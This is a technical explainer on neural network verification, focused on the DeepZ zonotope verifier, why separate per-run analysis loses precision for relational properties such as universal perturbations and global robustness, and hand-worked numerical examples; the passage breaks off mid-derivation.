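# DeepZ and other non-relational neural network verifiers: what is lost when runs are analysed separately

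## Verifying a network, and properties that compare several runs

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property on every input from some set. Testing can only sample such a set, so a network that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented a verifier called DeepZ, which computes a set containing every output a network can produce when its input varies within fixed bounds.

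DeepZ analyses one evaluation of a network at a time, which is enough for many properties. Other properties compare several evaluations. For example, an engineer may want to know whether the same distortion can fool an image classifier on several photographs, or whether a compressed copy of a network still agrees with the original. The inputs to these evaluations depend on one another, but DeepZ doesn't track that dependence. How much this matters varies greatly from one property to the next.

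### Networks, regions and proofs

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. In a ReLU network, affine layers alternate with ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers. An affine layer multiplies the list x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, giving Wx + b. A ReLU layer replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A classifier has one output for each class and predicts the class with the largest output. A run is one evaluation of a network on one input.

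*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and one output, the sum of the two hidden units. On the input (0.5, 0.5) the hidden units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If both inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the output is 2x₁ where x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere, so it always lies between 0 and 2. This bound is a small verification result, since it covers infinitely many inputs and could not have been established by sampling.

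A single-run verification problem consists of a region, which is the set of inputs the run may receive, and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the region. For an image classifier, the region usually contains all images in which each pixel's value is within ε of its value in a given image. If the condition is that the correct class still scores highest, the property is called local robustness. Singh and colleagues built DeepZ to prove this property.

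### Soundness, completeness and speed

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods. (Even soundness has its fine print: many complete verifiers are sound only for exact real arithmetic, whereas Singh and colleagues round DeepZ's bounds outwards to cover the rounding errors of a real computer.)

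Completeness is easier to give up. For programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out any tool that decides precisely whether each program is correct, so the designer has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. A ReLU network is much simpler than a general program, with no loops and a fixed number of steps. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist, but the amount of computation they need is an obstacle to using them.

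ReLUs are what make complete verification slow. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region behaves as an affine function, while a unit whose input can be negative or positive there is called unstable. Fixing every unstable unit as on or off reduces the whole network to a single affine function, which is easy to analyse, but forty unstable units allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking them individually. Still, as Urban and Miné note, the ReLU constraints make the problem NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every instance in polynomial time. When they wrote, complete methods generally took several hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods took at most a few minutes on networks with thousands. Those timings are now dated, but the division of labour has lasted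 better, and complete verifiers that split a problem into cases can use a fast incomplete verifier inside each case.

Verifiers gain speed by enclosing the exact set of possible values in a larger set with a simpler shape. The crudest choice is an interval for each number. In the small network above, the first hidden unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 3. A verifier that works this way is sound, because whatever holds on the larger set also holds on the exact set inside it. But it cannot prove that the output stays below 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. Singh and colleagues explain that such a failure can mean either that the property is false or that the enclosure was too coarse to prove it.

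DeepZ uses a better shape than intervals, but it belongs to the same sound and incomplete family.

### Properties over several runs

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) defines relational properties in a way that covers most properties that compare runs. A relational property over k runs has an input condition and an output condition. The input condition specifies a region for each run's input and an input link, which is a condition relating the k inputs to each other. The output condition applies to all k outputs together. The property holds if every choice of k inputs that satisfies the regions and the link produces k outputs that satisfy the output condition.

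In this formulation, the link usually bounds the difference between two inputs entry by entry, as L ≤ Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ U, where L and U are constant. If L equals U, the difference is fixed, so one input determines the other. The output condition joins linear inequalities with "and" and "or", and a single inequality may mix outputs from different runs.

Four examples will recur. A network resists universal perturbations on a set of images if no single small perturbation makes it misclassify every image in the set. A network is monotone in a feature if raising that feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the output. For example, a house-price model should be monotone in the number of rooms. Two networks are equivalent on a region if they give the same answer, or nearly the same, for every input in that region. A network is globally robust if any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space,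 get the same class, at least where the network is confident.

No single run can refute any of these. A universal perturbation has to fool the network on every image in the set, so one misclassified image is not enough. For the other three, a counterexample is a pair of runs, and each run may look fine on its own. For example, a predicted price of 300,000 for a house with four rooms is unremarkable unless the model predicts 320,000 for the same house with three.

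Checking local robustness on a hundred images also involves a hundred runs, but the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image. The choice for one image doesn't restrict the choice for any other, so the problem splits into a hundred independent ones, and a verifier loses no precision by analysing them one at a time. Separate analysis loses information when the runs are linked, however many there are, because a single-run verifier cannot represent the link.

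### Hyperproperties and self-composition

Security researchers met this difficulty well before anyone tried to verify neural networks. Clarkson and Schneider gave it a general theory in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They model a system as the set of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one execution. A trace property is a condition on single traces, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", and a system satisfies it if each of its traces does. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces, and many security policies can only be expressed this way. Noninterference, for instance, requires that commands from users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. Checking it requires comparing each execution with another from which the high-clearance commands are missing.

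Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite number of observations. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all executions. However slow the observed executions are, enough fast ones could still bring the mean below the limit. By contrast, every violation of a k-safety hyperproperty shows up in at most k finite traces, and no further behaviour can undo it. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate k-safety with a system that splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per execution. Each output is harmless alone, but k executions that together reveal every share violate the policy.

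A run of a feed-forward network always ends after the same number of steps, so a relational property over k runs, in the form defined above, is a k-safety property almost by construction. If the property is false, k inputs are enough to refute it. Local robustness is a safety property of single runs, while global robustness compares two runs and is a 2-safety property. Athavale and colleagues report that verifiers for local robustness can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for global robustness were limited to tens.

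The standard way to handle k-safety is to combine several executions into one. For two executions, the technique is called self-composition (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011, *Secure information flow by self-composition*). It runs a program P and then a copy P′, in which every variable is renamed, as a single program. Secure information flow in P then becomes a property of individual executions of the combined program. If the public variables of P and P′ agree at the start, they must agree at the end, whatever values the secret variables hold.

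Clarkson and Schneider generalised this to any k. Their k-product of a system has traces made of k-tuples of states, so one trace of the product records k executions side by side. They proved that for every k-safety hyperproperty there is an ordinary safety property that the product satisfies if and only if the original system satisfies the hyperproperty. The translation itself therefore loses nothing. They also defined products of different systems, which are needed to compare two networks.

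### The product network

For neural networks, the construction places k copies of the network side by side. The resulting product network takes all k inputs as one long list and returns all k outputs. It is also a feed-forward ReLU network. Its weight matrices have the original weights in blocks along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so no connection leads from one copy to another. Two different networks can be compared by placing them side by side in the same way. Any relational property over k runs becomes a single-run property of the product network, so it seems that an ordinary verifier could check it.

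A complete verifier could, in principle, decide a property that compares several runs. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) consider the exact encoding as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, it needs one whole-number variable for each ReLU in each run, so comparing five images on a network with 200 ReLUs would need 1,000 such variables. Solving time can grow exponentially with that number, and Banerjee and Singh judge the approach practically infeasible even for small networks.

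Fast verifiers have a different problem. The copies in the product network are not connected to each other, so the link between their inputs is specified only in the joint input set, not in the weights. A verifier that gives each copy its own input region and bounds the copies one after another therefore loses the link before the first layer, and using the product network brings no benefit.

For example, if two copies of the small network from earlier receive the same input, their outputs are identical and the difference between them is always 0. With exact bounds on each copy alone, we know only that each output lies between 0 and 2, so we can conclude only that the difference lies between −2 and 2. Because the bounds on each copy are already exact, a more precise single-run verifier would not reduce this error.

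Banerjee and Singh make the corresponding point about universal perturbations. Suppose each of two images has some perturbation that fools the network, but no single perturbation fools it on both. The network then resists universal perturbations on this pair, but a verifier that analyses each image separately cannot prove it, because each image is vulnerable on its own. This holds for both complete and incomplete single-run verifiers.

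According to Banerjee and Singh, an earlier verifier by Khedr and Shoukry builds the product network but loses precision because it then treats all k runs as independent. RaVeN, the verifier of Banerjee and colleagues, also starts from a product network and can use DeepZ to bound each copy. Because DeepZ analyses the copies "in isolation", RaVeN needs a second analysis that bounds the differences between them layer by layer. RaVeN is also sound and incomplete, so it makes approximations of its own, but it keeps some of the link between the copies.

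### Two meanings of "relational"

A relational verifier, such as RaVeN, keeps some link between runs while it bounds them. Banerjee and colleagues class DeepZ as non-relational. Readers who come from program analysis will probably find that odd, since the shapes DeepZ uses are a textbook example of a relational method.

The confusion comes from the terminology of abstract interpretation, the theory behind DeepZ. Cousot and Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s as a general theory of sound approximation for programs. In this theory, an abstract domain is a family of shapes for enclosing sets of values, and it is relational if its shapes can express how one variable depends on another. Intervals are not relational. In the small network, the first hidden unit reaches its maximum of 2 only at the input (1, 1), where the second unit is 0. Two separate intervals can't represent this dependence,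 which is why the bound was 3 when the true value was 2.

DeepZ uses zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus weighted noise symbols, variables that range from −1 to 1. Quantities that share a noise symbol vary together. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (Adjé, Garoche and Werey, 2014) gives a simple example. Let x = ε₁ and y = ε₂, so both range from −1 to 1. Then x − x = ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, while x − y = ε₁ − ε₂ ranges from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 in both cases. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) had already described in more general form how shared symbols preserve correlations between program variables. *Quadratic Zonotopes* calls the zonotope domain relational. Its computational complexity grows linearly with the number of noise symbols, while most other relational domains are at least cubic.

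DeepZ tracks relations between quantities within a single run, but not across runs. Banerjee and colleagues call it non-relational because it lacks relations across runs, though it is also correct to call it relational within a run. If each run has its own noise symbols, the analysis computes the difference between two outputs as x − y, even when the inputs are the same and it should compute x − x.

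Zonotopes can also be used to analyse two runs together. Athavale and colleagues describe verifiers in which two runs share their noise symbols, and remark that without the sharing, the bound on the difference between the runs would be no tighter than simply subtracting one zonotope from the other. DeepZ is non-relational because it gives every run a separate region and a fresh set of noise symbols.

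## How DeepZ bounds a single run

DeepZ analyses a run layer by layer, computing an enclosure of the values after each layer from the previous enclosure. Apart from rounding, all the imprecision in analysing a ReLU network comes from the unstable ReLUs, which DeepZ has to replace with a simpler shape. This loss arises within a single run, so it is present whether or not that run is compared with another.

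### Forerunners

Zonotopes predate neural network verification and build on affine arithmetic, a technique for computing with uncertain numbers. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, implemented an abstract domain for program analysis based on affine arithmetic and connected it to APRON, an open-source library of such domains. Goubault and Putot (2009) report that FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser, uses an early version of the domain, extended to track floating-point error.

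*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought abstract interpretation to neural networks. It defined abstract transformers for the common layer types, which are rules that turn an enclosure of a layer's inputs into an enclosure of its outputs. AI2 could already use zonotopes, but it treated the ReLU, max(0, x), as a branch, as a general-purpose program analyser does. It cut the enclosure at x = 0, followed each half, and joined the results. This works poorly with zonotopes. *A logical product approach to zonotope intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) points out that the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, and that there may be no best zonotope to replace it. Singh and colleagues found AI2's ReLU rule slow and imprecise, and blamed the join, which takes a lot of computation. They replaced the rule with a short formula that needs neither a cut nor a join.

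### Affine forms

An affine form for a quantity x is an expression

x = c + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₚηₚ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed coefficients, and each noise symbol η ranges from −1 to 1. A zonotope is a list of affine forms, one per neuron, over the same symbols. For an image region of radius ε, each pixel's form has the original pixel value as its centre and ε as the coefficient of a symbol of its own. A 28 × 28 greyscale image therefore starts with 784 symbols, and the zonotope matches the region exactly.

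An affine layer only multiplies these expressions by constants and adds them, so the results are also affine forms. If the centres form a list c and the coefficients a matrix G, the layer Wx + b produces the centres Wc + b and the coefficients WG. The new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. Athavale and colleagues state the slightly stronger fact that the match still holds if we fix some of the symbols at particular values. So for this layer, the analysis keeps the exact ranges and how each neuron depends on each symbol.

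The upper bound of a form is its centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and the lower bound is its centre minus that sum. The form can reach both bounds because the symbols vary independently, so each can take whichever end of its range raises or lowers the total. In the small network of the previous section, both inputs run from 0 to 1, so x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₂. Their sum is 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂, which ranges from 0 to 2. Their difference is 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂, which ranges from −1 to 1.

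### The ReLU rule

Suppose the input x of a ReLU ranges from l to u. If l is at least 0, the output y has the same affine form as x, and if u is at most 0, y is 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph of y = max(0, x) bends at the origin, so no affine form can represent it exactly.

DeepZ encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and top and bottom edges both of slope λ. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this as shearing a box. An upright box of height u would also be sound, but tilting its top and bottom edges gives a tighter fit.

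For any slope λ between 0 and 1, the highest bottom edge is y = λx, which touches the graph at the origin. The top edge is y = λx + h, where h must be large enough to keep the edge on or above the graph. Because the graph is convex, we only need to check its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u), which require h ≥ −λl and h ≥ (1 − λ)u respectively. The smallest sound h is therefore the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u, and the area of the parallelogram is h(u − l).

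As λ increases, −λl grows and (1 − λ)u shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at

λ = u / (u − l), where h = −ul / (u − l).

At this slope the top edge passes through both ends of the graph. To write the parallelogram as an affine form, DeepZ takes the line halfway between the edges and adds a new noise symbol that reaches up and down by half the height:

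y = λx + μ + μ·η_new, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

In the small network, the unit with input x₁ − x₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so the unit's output is 0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃. When we add the other hidden unit, which is stable, the network's output becomes 1.25 + 0.75η₁ + 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃, which ranges from 0 to 2.5. The exact range is 0 to 2, and intervals gave 0 to 3. (Athavale and colleagues work the same example with 0.5 in place of μ. That is also sound, but looser, and it brings the range back to 0 to 3.)

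Singh and colleagues proved that, for each ReLU, this slope gives the smallest area in the plane of x and y among all zonotope approximations that change only the form of y. They could have minimised the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but that would take too much computation, and the rule would no longer apply to each unit separately. Neither criterion guarantees the tightest bound at the network's output, as the next example will show.

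### What the new symbol costs

The true gap between the ReLU and the middle line is a function of x, but not an affine one. DeepZ records only how large the gap can be, and lets the new symbol vary freely. This throws away some dependence even within a run. Take two units that both compute max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, but each receives its own new symbol. When DeepZ subtracts one from the other, the terms in x cancel and the new symbols don't, so the difference ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. (Intervals do worse still, with −1 to 1.)

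New symbols also add computation. Applying the ReLU rule to one unit takes time proportional to p, the number of symbols, and an affine layer with n inputs and m outputs takes roughly m × n × p multiplications if its weight matrix is dense. Increasing ε enlarges the input region and makes more units unstable, which adds symbols and slows DeepZ down. DeepZ also loses precision as ε grows, because forms with wide ranges in one layer make more units unstable in the next.

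DeepZ handles the sigmoid and tanh functions, two smooth S-shaped alternatives to ReLU, in a similar way. The bottom edge of the parallelogram passes through the function's value at l, and the top edge passes through its value at u. The slope is the smaller of the function's derivatives at the two ends, which is the steepest slope that is still sound. Such a unit always needs a new symbol unless its input is a single point. The output form has exactly the same range as the function. For a sigmoid with inputs from −2 to 2, both run from about 0.12 to 0.88. The ReLU form has a wider range than the function, because its lower bound, λl, is negative and a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

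### A worked run

Banerjee and colleagues explain RaVeN, their relational verifier, on a small network where this defect matters a lot. The network has two inputs and computes

- x₃ = x₁ − x₂ and x₄ = −2x₁ + x₂,
- o₁ = ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₄) and o₂ = −o₁.

The first run starts from the input (14, 11), and each coordinate may move by up to 6. The network classifies the input correctly if o₁ − o₂ is at least 0. At (14, 11) itself, x₃ is 3 and x₄ is −17, so o₁ = 3 and o₂ = −3, and the classification is correct.

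The inputs have the forms x₁ = 14 + 6η₁ and x₂ = 11 + 6η₂. Both ReLUs are unstable. For x₃, which ranges from −9 to 15, the rule gives λ = 15/24 = 0.625 and μ = 135/48 = 2.8125. For x₄, which ranges from −35 to 1, it gives λ = 1/36 and μ = 35/72, or about 0.486. The rest is addition:

| Quantity | Affine form | DeepZ range | Interval range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 3 + 6η₁ − 6η₂ | −9 to 15 | −9 to 15 |
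| x₄ | −17 − 12η₁ + 6η₂ | −35 to 1 | −35 to 1 |
| ReLU(x₃) | 4.688 + 3.75η₁ − 3.75η₂ + 2.813η₃ | −5.625 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| ReLU(x₄) | 0.014 − 0.333η₁ + 0.167η₂ + 0.486η₄ | −0.972 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| o₁ − o₂ | 9.347 + 8.167η₁ − 7.833η₂ + 5.625η₃ − 0.972η₄ | −13.25 to 31.94 | −2 to 30 |

(In their appendix, Banerjee and colleagues print the last form under the label o₁, but the coefficients are those of o₁ − o₂.)

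The true minimum of o₁ − o₂ is −2. The difference equals 2 ReLU(x₃) − 2 ReLU(x₄), and it cannot be lower than −2 because ReLU(x₃) is at least 0 and ReLU(x₄) is at most 1. The input (8, 17) reaches this minimum, with x₃ = −9 and x₄ = 1. The network therefore misclassifies some inputs in this region, so no sound verifier can prove it robust there. The size of the bound still matters, because a relational verifier may build on it when it adds a second run.

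Plain intervals give the exact answer here, while DeepZ is off by 11.25. DeepZ's minimum occurs at the same input, (8, 17), with η₃ = −1 and η₄ = 1. At this input x₃ = −9, so the true ReLU output is 0, but the bottom edge of the parallelogram is at 0.625 × (−9) = −5.625. Doubling this gap gives the full error of 11.25. The ReLU on x₄ adds no error because x₄ is at its upper end, where the top edge of its parallelogram meets the ReLU graph.

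Interval analysis loses no precision here because ReLU(x₃) is smallest at the same input where ReLU(x₄) is largest. It ignores the dependence between them, but the extreme values it combines do occur together. In the small network, the hidden units peaked at different inputs, so the affine forms helped.

A different slope would also have avoided the problem. With λ = 0 for both ReLUs, the parallelograms become upright boxes, the outputs range from 0 to 15 and from 0 to 1, and the lower bound is −2. But the box for x₃ has an area of 360, against 135 for the parallelogram, so the smallest-area rule excludes it. The rule is a sensible guess about what will help later layers, but it doesn't take those layers into account.

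One could also run both analyses and keep the tighter bound for each quantity, which gives −2 in this example. But DeepZ cannot write "and y ≥ 0" into the affine form itself, because a zonotope with a piece cut off is in general not a zonotope. Ghorbal and colleagues combined zonotopes with intervals and other simple polyhedral shapes to get around this limitation in program analysis.

### The 2018 experiments

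Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on local robustness using the first 100 test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of ten minutes per run. On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), and up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower and much less precise than either. A verifier based on duality, a technique from optimisation, timed out on every run.

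The headline results were for larger networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses a verifier's own approximations during training:

| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
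| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

In the ConvBig rows, DeepZ slows down and proves less as the region grows. It is unclear from these rows how much of the drop from 97% to 37% is approximation loss, since larger regions also contain more real misclassifications. The CIFAR-10 result is for a far smaller perturbation than the others. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.006 is about 1.5 levels, while 0.1 is about 25 levels.

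DeepZ proved more properties on the defended versions of a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network than on the undefended version. On the version trained with DiffAI, it proved 75% of the properties at ε = 0.01. Defensive training made little difference on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 3,010 hidden units. The activation function also mattered. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 82% of the properties on a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid units, but only 33% on the version with tanh units.

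### DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepZ's parallelogram has the same slope above and below a ReLU, but a verifier can use different slopes. DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), allows this. It gives each neuron a numerical lower and upper bound, plus two affine expressions in earlier neurons, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the straight line between the ends of the graph, which is also DeepZ's top edge. The lower expression is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever gives the smaller triangle.

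DeepPoly computes numerical bounds by working backwards through the network, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes. To find a neuron's lower bound, it starts from the neuron's lower expression and replaces each earlier neuron with its own lower expression if the coefficient is positive, or its upper expression if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only network inputs remain, then inserts the input bounds. DeepZ needs only a single forward pass. CROWN, which a different group published at about the same time as DeepZ, uses affine upper and lower bounds and backward substitution, as DeepPoly does.

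DeepPoly's triangle has a smaller area than DeepZ's parallelogram unless u = −l, when the areas are equal. But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular network. In the worked run, x₃ ranges from −9 to 15, so DeepPoly picks y ≥ x for its ReLU. At the input (8, 17), this permits an output as low as −9, while DeepZ permits one as low as −5.625. Backward substitution then gives a lower bound of −20 for o₁ − o₂, compared with −13.25 for DeepZ and −2 for intervals. With y ≥ 0, DeepPoly's bound would also have been −2.

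DeepPoly has become more popular than DeepZ on real networks. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* calls it one of the most widely used verifiers of its kind. In their basic form, DeepPoly and CROWN also bound one run at a time, so they are non-relational like DeepZ. Their descendants include complete verifiers that use case splitting.

### DeepZ today

DeepZ is no longer the most scalable verifier for local robustness, but researchers still use it, mostly as a component. Besides RaVeN, one example is TwoSafe, the global robustness verifier of Athavale and colleagues, whose zonotopes start from DeepZ's ReLU treatment. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) adapted the ReLU rule to networks that repeat a computation until it settles, rather than using a fixed number of layers. Its variant adds a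 box to the zonotope to hold some of the ReLU error. It also needs little computation to check whether one enclosure contains another, which the analysis of such a loop requires. The rule has also become a test case for checking verifiers. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that automatically proves DeepZ's transformer sound.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most recent timings. Its system, Scepter, prepares a verifier in advance for a particular network architecture, so the verifier doesn't have to work out the layout of its coefficient matrices again for every input region. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds. On a GPU, Scepter ran DeepZ 13.1 times faster than Neuton, the general framework it builds on, and 2.83 times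 faster than IVAN, another verifier that includes DeepZ. On CPUs, it was 522 times faster than the DeepZ in ERAN, a verification toolkit from ETH Zurich, where DeepZ originated. These figures are geometric means over the networks that both systems in each comparison completed.

The largest network DeepZ analysed with Scepter was a ResNet18 with 558,000 neurons, 7.8 times as many as the best earlier implementation in the comparison could handle. DeepZ completed neither of the two networks with over a million neurons, whereas DeepPoly completed a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. A likely reason is the memory DeepZ needs for its noise symbols. A layer of 100,000 neurons with 50,000 symbols has up to five billion coefficients, which take 20 gigabytes in single precision if stored in full.

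In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) used DeepZ for a task with many similar runs. They considered an attacker who may change a few pixels of an image to any value. Each choice of pixels gives a separate region to verify, so a single image can produce tens of thousands of verification problems. Their tool, FastCert, extends DeepZ and tries to reuse proofs. If DeepZ has already proved that a box of values at a middle layer is safe, any later problem whose values at that layer fall inside the box needs no further work. Across their tests, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier reuse method.

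For the question of how good DeepZ's bounds are, their baseline figures are more interesting than the speedup. Das and colleagues ran DeepZ and plain intervals on the same 750,000 problems per network. For CIFAR-10, with one of their two ways of generating problems, the shares proved were:

| How the network was trained | DeepZ | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| PGD (training on simulated attacks) | 58.1% | 14.4% |
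| CURE (certified training against several kinds of perturbation) | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Certified patch defence, medium network | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Certified patch defence, big network | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Certified patch defence, convolutional network | 85.3% | 96.8% |

On the two networks without certified training, DeepZ proved about four times as many properties as intervals did, and intervals took only 15 to 18% less time. DeepZ needed about seven milliseconds per problem. Intervals proved more properties on the networks with a certified patch defence, which trains a network so that a verifier can rule out attacks confined to a small patch of the image. The reason is probably that this training makes interval bounds tight, so the affine forms have little dependence to exploit, while DeepZ still loses precision because its parallelograms allow negative ReLU outputs. The toy example with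 bounds of −13.25 and −2 is extreme, but the same effect can decide thousands of real verification problems.

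## One perturbation added to two inputs, worked by hand

This section adds a second run to the network from the previous section. Banerjee and colleagues use this network to show how RaVeN proves that no universal perturbation exists, and it is small enough to check every number by hand. The exact answers are known, so the error DeepZ makes inside each run can be measured separately from the error caused by dropping the link between the two inputs.

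### Two inputs and one perturbation

The first input is (14, 11), whose correct class is class 1, and the second is (11, 14), whose correct class is class 2. An attacker picks two numbers, d₁ and d₂, each between −6 and 6, and adds d₁ to the first coordinate of both inputs and d₂ to the second. The attacker wins if the network misclassifies both perturbed inputs.

Let F₁ be the margin o₁ − o₂ in the first run and F₂ the margin o₂ − o₁ in the second. A run is right if its margin is at least 0, so a tie counts as correct. Since o₂ = −o₁ in this network, the margins are

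F₁ = 2 ReLU(3 + d₁ − d₂) − 2 ReLU(−17 − 2d₁ + d₂),

F₂ = 2 ReLU(−8 − 2d₁ + d₂) − 2 ReLU(−3 + d₁ − d₂).

The attacker needs both margins to be negative at once, so the verifier must prove that max(F₁, F₂) is never negative. Without perturbation, F₁ is 6 and F₂ is 0, so the network only just gets the second input right.

With two numbers to choose, we can map every successful attack. F₁ is negative exactly where −2d₁ + d₂ is more than 17, which is a tiny triangle in the corner at (−6, 6). It covers about 0.2% of the square of allowed perturbations. F₂ is negative exactly where d₁ − d₂ is more than 3, which is a triangle in the opposite corner, at (6, −6), covering 28% of the square. The triangles don't overlap, so the property is true. It is only just true, because at (0, 6) every hidden unit outputs 0 in both runs and both margins are 0. (If ties counted as errors, this perturbation would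 fool the network on both inputs.)

Nobody can draw such a map for an image with hundreds of pixels, which is why verifiers work with bounds.

### Bounding the second run

For the first run, DeepZ gave a lower bound of −13.25 on F₁, while the true minimum is −2. The second run gets its own noise symbols, so its inputs are 11 + 6η₁ and 14 + 6η₂. The two hidden units then receive

- x₃ = −3 + 6η₁ − 6η₂, which ranges from −15 to 9,
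- x₄ = −8 − 12η₁ + 6η₂, which ranges from −26 to 10.

Both units are unstable. The ReLU rule gives a slope of 9/24 = 0.375 and a μ of 2.8125 for the first, and a slope of 10/36 ≈ 0.278 and a μ of about 3.611 for the second. Subtracting the first output from the second and doubling the result gives

F₂ = −0.597 − 11.167η₁ + 7.833η₂ − 5.625η₃ + 7.222η₄,

which ranges from −32.44 to 31.25. (Banerjee and colleagues print −31.44 for the lower bound, but the coefficients in their appendix give −32.44.)

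The true minimum of F₂ is −18. The attacker reaches it with the perturbation (6, −6), which moves the second input to (17, 8). At that point x₃ is 9 and x₄ is −26, so the ReLU outputs are 9 and 0. DeepZ's minimum occurs at the same input. DeepZ computes the first output exactly, because x₃ is at the upper end of its range, but the bottom edge of the parallelogram for x₄ allows a second output of −7.22 instead of 0. Doubling that difference gives the whole error of 14.44. Plain intervals are exact here, as they were for the first run.

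DeepZ's lower bounds are negative for both runs, so it cannot rule out a universal perturbation. A perfect single-run verifier could not rule one out either, because the true minima, −2 and −18, are also negative.

### Approximation loss and separation loss

Both losses can be measured as error in the lower bound on max(F₁, F₂). If a verifier has proved only that F₁ ≥ a and F₂ ≥ b, the best lower bound that follows is max(a, b). DeepZ's bounds give −13.25, the exact minima of F₁ and F₂ give −2, and the true minimum of max(F₁, F₂) is 0. DeepZ's total error of 13.25 is therefore 11.25 of approximation loss plus 2 of separation loss.

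Switching to intervals removes the larger loss in this example, but no improvement to the analysis of single runs can remove the remaining loss of 2.

Changing the size of the perturbation shows each loss on its own. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, there are three cases:

- **ε up to 1.5.** All the ReLUs in both runs are stable. DeepZ is exact and proves the property from either run.
- **ε between 1.5 and 17/3, or about 5.67.** The first run is right on its whole region, so an exact single-run verifier proves the property, and so do intervals. DeepZ fails, because x₃ has become unstable and its parallelogram permits negative outputs. The only obstacle is approximation loss.
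- **ε above 17/3.** Each input has an attack of its own, and every single-run verifier fails.

The property itself holds for every ε, as a short proof below shows. Banerjee and colleagues chose ε = 6, which is just inside the third range.

### Sharing the perturbation

The simplest fix keeps DeepZ's analysis of each run and reconnects the inputs afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this method to an earlier verifier by Zeng and colleagues. They call it the I/O formulation because it relates outputs directly to inputs.

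In each of DeepZ's forms for the margins, η₃ and η₄ come from the ReLU approximations. Setting them to their worst values leaves a lower bound that depends only on the input:

F₁ ≥ 2.75 + 8.167η₁ − 7.833η₂,

F₂ ≥ −13.444 − 11.167η₁ + 7.833η₂.

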